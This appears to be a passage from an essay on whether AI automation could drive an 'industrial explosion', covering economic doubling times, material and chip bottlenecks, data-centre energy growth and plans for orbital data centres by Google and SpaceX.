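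*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double about once a year. Doubling now takes decades, because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and a new factory is useless without workers. The more detailed *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives growth rates of 0.59 to 0.95 per year. Dividing 0.69 by these rates gives doubling times of 9 months to 1.2 years. If some output is consumed, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, cheaper, shorter-lived factories and other changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

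These calculations already include construction time. In a six-month project, materials sit idle for three months on average, because some arrive at the start and others near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The economy would also start with few robots and the wrong mix of industries. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity.

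Mining is less of an obstacle than it seems. Copper is one of the harder cases. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, and building ten times as much capital would lower that to about 0.15 percent. At around 0.1 percent, the copper is bound up in ordinary minerals, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

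Chips may be a more serious bottleneck. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* objected that factories for the most advanced chips are very hard to expand, and the reply was that they make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. That addresses cost better than delay, since even a cheap component can hold up everything else if nobody ordered the machines to make it three years in advance.

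Current production also has limits. According to Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt's *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that manufacturers will build enough chips to supply more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of precision gears would cap humanoid production at around 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which robot makers would reach in five years if they doubled production every year. Automated engineers and gear factories could relax both limits once they exist.

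Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours. His argument is weaker for the most advanced chips. A few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply most of what is needed to make them, so a small group of governments could restrict production for a long time if they agreed.

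Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Households might not buy it all, but governments in an arms race could buy almost any amount. So whether an economy would double every year depends on what its owners want as well as what its factories can produce.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Many economists expect much slower growth, because production needs tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A restaurant with infinitely fast cooks and one waiter still serves only as many people as the waiter can. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links" and argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until automation has removed the vast majority of them.

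*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula for how much this matters in research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing is unlimited, the most that L human workers can achieve is proportional to

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone can move to that work. Output can then grow at most 20-fold at σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace each other, and at most 400-fold at σ = 1/2.

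Binder uses the 20-fold figure to answer the economists. He thinks that by the time production has grown that much, engineers will probably have automated the last tasks too. His figure corresponds to the strictest case in the formula. The main disagreement is therefore about how long the last tasks will take to automate, which the formula does not cover.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American history to estimate how quickly AI could speed up economic growth. They calculated that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues this pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, their model reaches infinite income, but not until around 2060. They call their measure of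 automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year. A larger problem with estimating from history is that it contains no example of a machine that could learn most jobs.

Other models allow for faster growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and other economists found that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, where people may keep some jobs simply because computing is limited and automating those jobs is expensive. If computing were unlimited, people would keep them only if machines could not do some essential physical task at all. Human bodies already do these tasks, so machines that do them are physically possible, but designing them might take decades.

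### Fifty-five gigawatts

The world is still far from any of these ceilings. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, about three million times as much, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Data centres would have to double their energy use about 22 times to match the sunlight reaching Earth and 53 times to match the Sun's total output.

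In 2024 they used about 415 TWh. At that rate of growth, their consumption would double about every 4.4 years. The table shows how long consumption would take to reach each ceiling at this rate and two others.

| Doubling time | All sunlight reaching the Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 years (growth from 2024 to 2025) | 96 years | 234 years |
| 6.5 years (if the 2024 figure were 5 percent too low) | 140 years | 340 years |
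| 1 year (an industrial explosion) | 22 years | 53 years |

This calculation extends a single year's growth over more than two centuries, so it is not a forecast. A small error in one estimate shifts the result by generations. Growth would also meet other obstacles long before the end. After about six doublings, or 27 years, data centres would need as much electricity as the world now generates. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would leave none for crops.

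The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use nearly 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*. That would be one doubling, which is roughly in line with recent growth and far short of an industrial explosion.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to take some of this growth into space. A satellite that follows the line between day and night stays in almost constant sunlight, and Google says solar panels there can produce up to eight times as much energy as panels on the ground. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's plan, Project Suncatcher. In its example cluster, 81 satellites carrying Google's AI chips fly within a kilometre of the centre and exchange data by laser. On the ground, a pair of Google's laser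 links carried 1.6 terabits per second, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

SpaceX's plans are much larger. When the company took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026, Musk wrote that space was the only way to scale AI in the long term. Launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. He said the combined company's purpose was to scale up to "make a sentient sun", a phrase that would fit in one of Kurzweil's books. In November, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites, as Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports.

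Companies have launched very little AI hardware into orbit so far. The start-up Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its chips, which together are about as powerful as one server. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off. Google has since booked a launch for more satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*.

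SpaceX has not launched any of its AI satellites yet. In August, Musk expected the first launch in late 2027 and "significant scale" in 2028, according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*. On 1 December, Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026).

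Physics does not rule these plans out. A satellite can lose heat only by radiation, since space has no air or water to carry it away. An ideal panel at 300 K that radiates from both sides needs an area of about 110 square metres to shed 100 kilowatts. The solar panels that supply this power would cover about three times that area. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) treats heat, energy supply and radiation damage as problems that engineers have to solve together, because each affects the rest of the spacecraft.

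Weight is a harder problem. SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite. An Nvidia DGX H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and uses about 10 kilowatts, so it exceeds that limit even without solar panels or radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes to save weight by putting solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels, with chips half a metre apart and copper cables instead of lasers.

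Even at SpaceX's target weight of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the savings from putting computing in orbit would be modest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launches could cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. At $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of computing would cost $2,000, compared with about $3,000 for five years of electricity on the ground at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same launch would cost $35,000 at roughly $3,500 per kilogram, a typical Falcon 9 price today.

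Servers cost about $23,000 per kilowatt, according to figures in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. If about one in eight failed early because no technician could reach them, the loss would cancel the saving on electricity. Musk has claimed that AI could become cheaper to run in space than on Earth within about three years. That looks far too early unless launch prices fall much faster than Google expects.

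### More data centres, or converted matter?

For now, these are plans for more data centres. Machines on Earth would make every chip and solar panel, and rockets would carry them into orbit. Moving a computer into orbit does not turn any more matter into computers. A million satellites of one tonne each would contain 10^9 kilograms of hardware, compared with the 10^27 kilograms in Kurzweil's calculation for the solar system. At 100 kilowatts each, they would use less than twice as much power as the world's data centres did in 2025.

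In his February announcement, Musk also imagined factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material and launch them with electromagnets. This would be a crude form of matter conversion, and like the plan for dismantling Mercury, it could grow without lifting everything from Earth. But by December 2026, nobody had made a working computer chip or solar panel from material mined in space.

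The clearest way to tell the two apart would be to see whether computing capacity in space kept doubling after deliveries from Earth stopped. If it did, the machines there would be converting matter, and if it levelled off, they would still be a branch of industry on Earth. Even lunar factories that made 99 percent of each satellite would fail this test. They would turn every tonne of chips from Earth into 100 tonnes of satellites, but their growth would depend on those imports, as with Drexler's clanking replicators.
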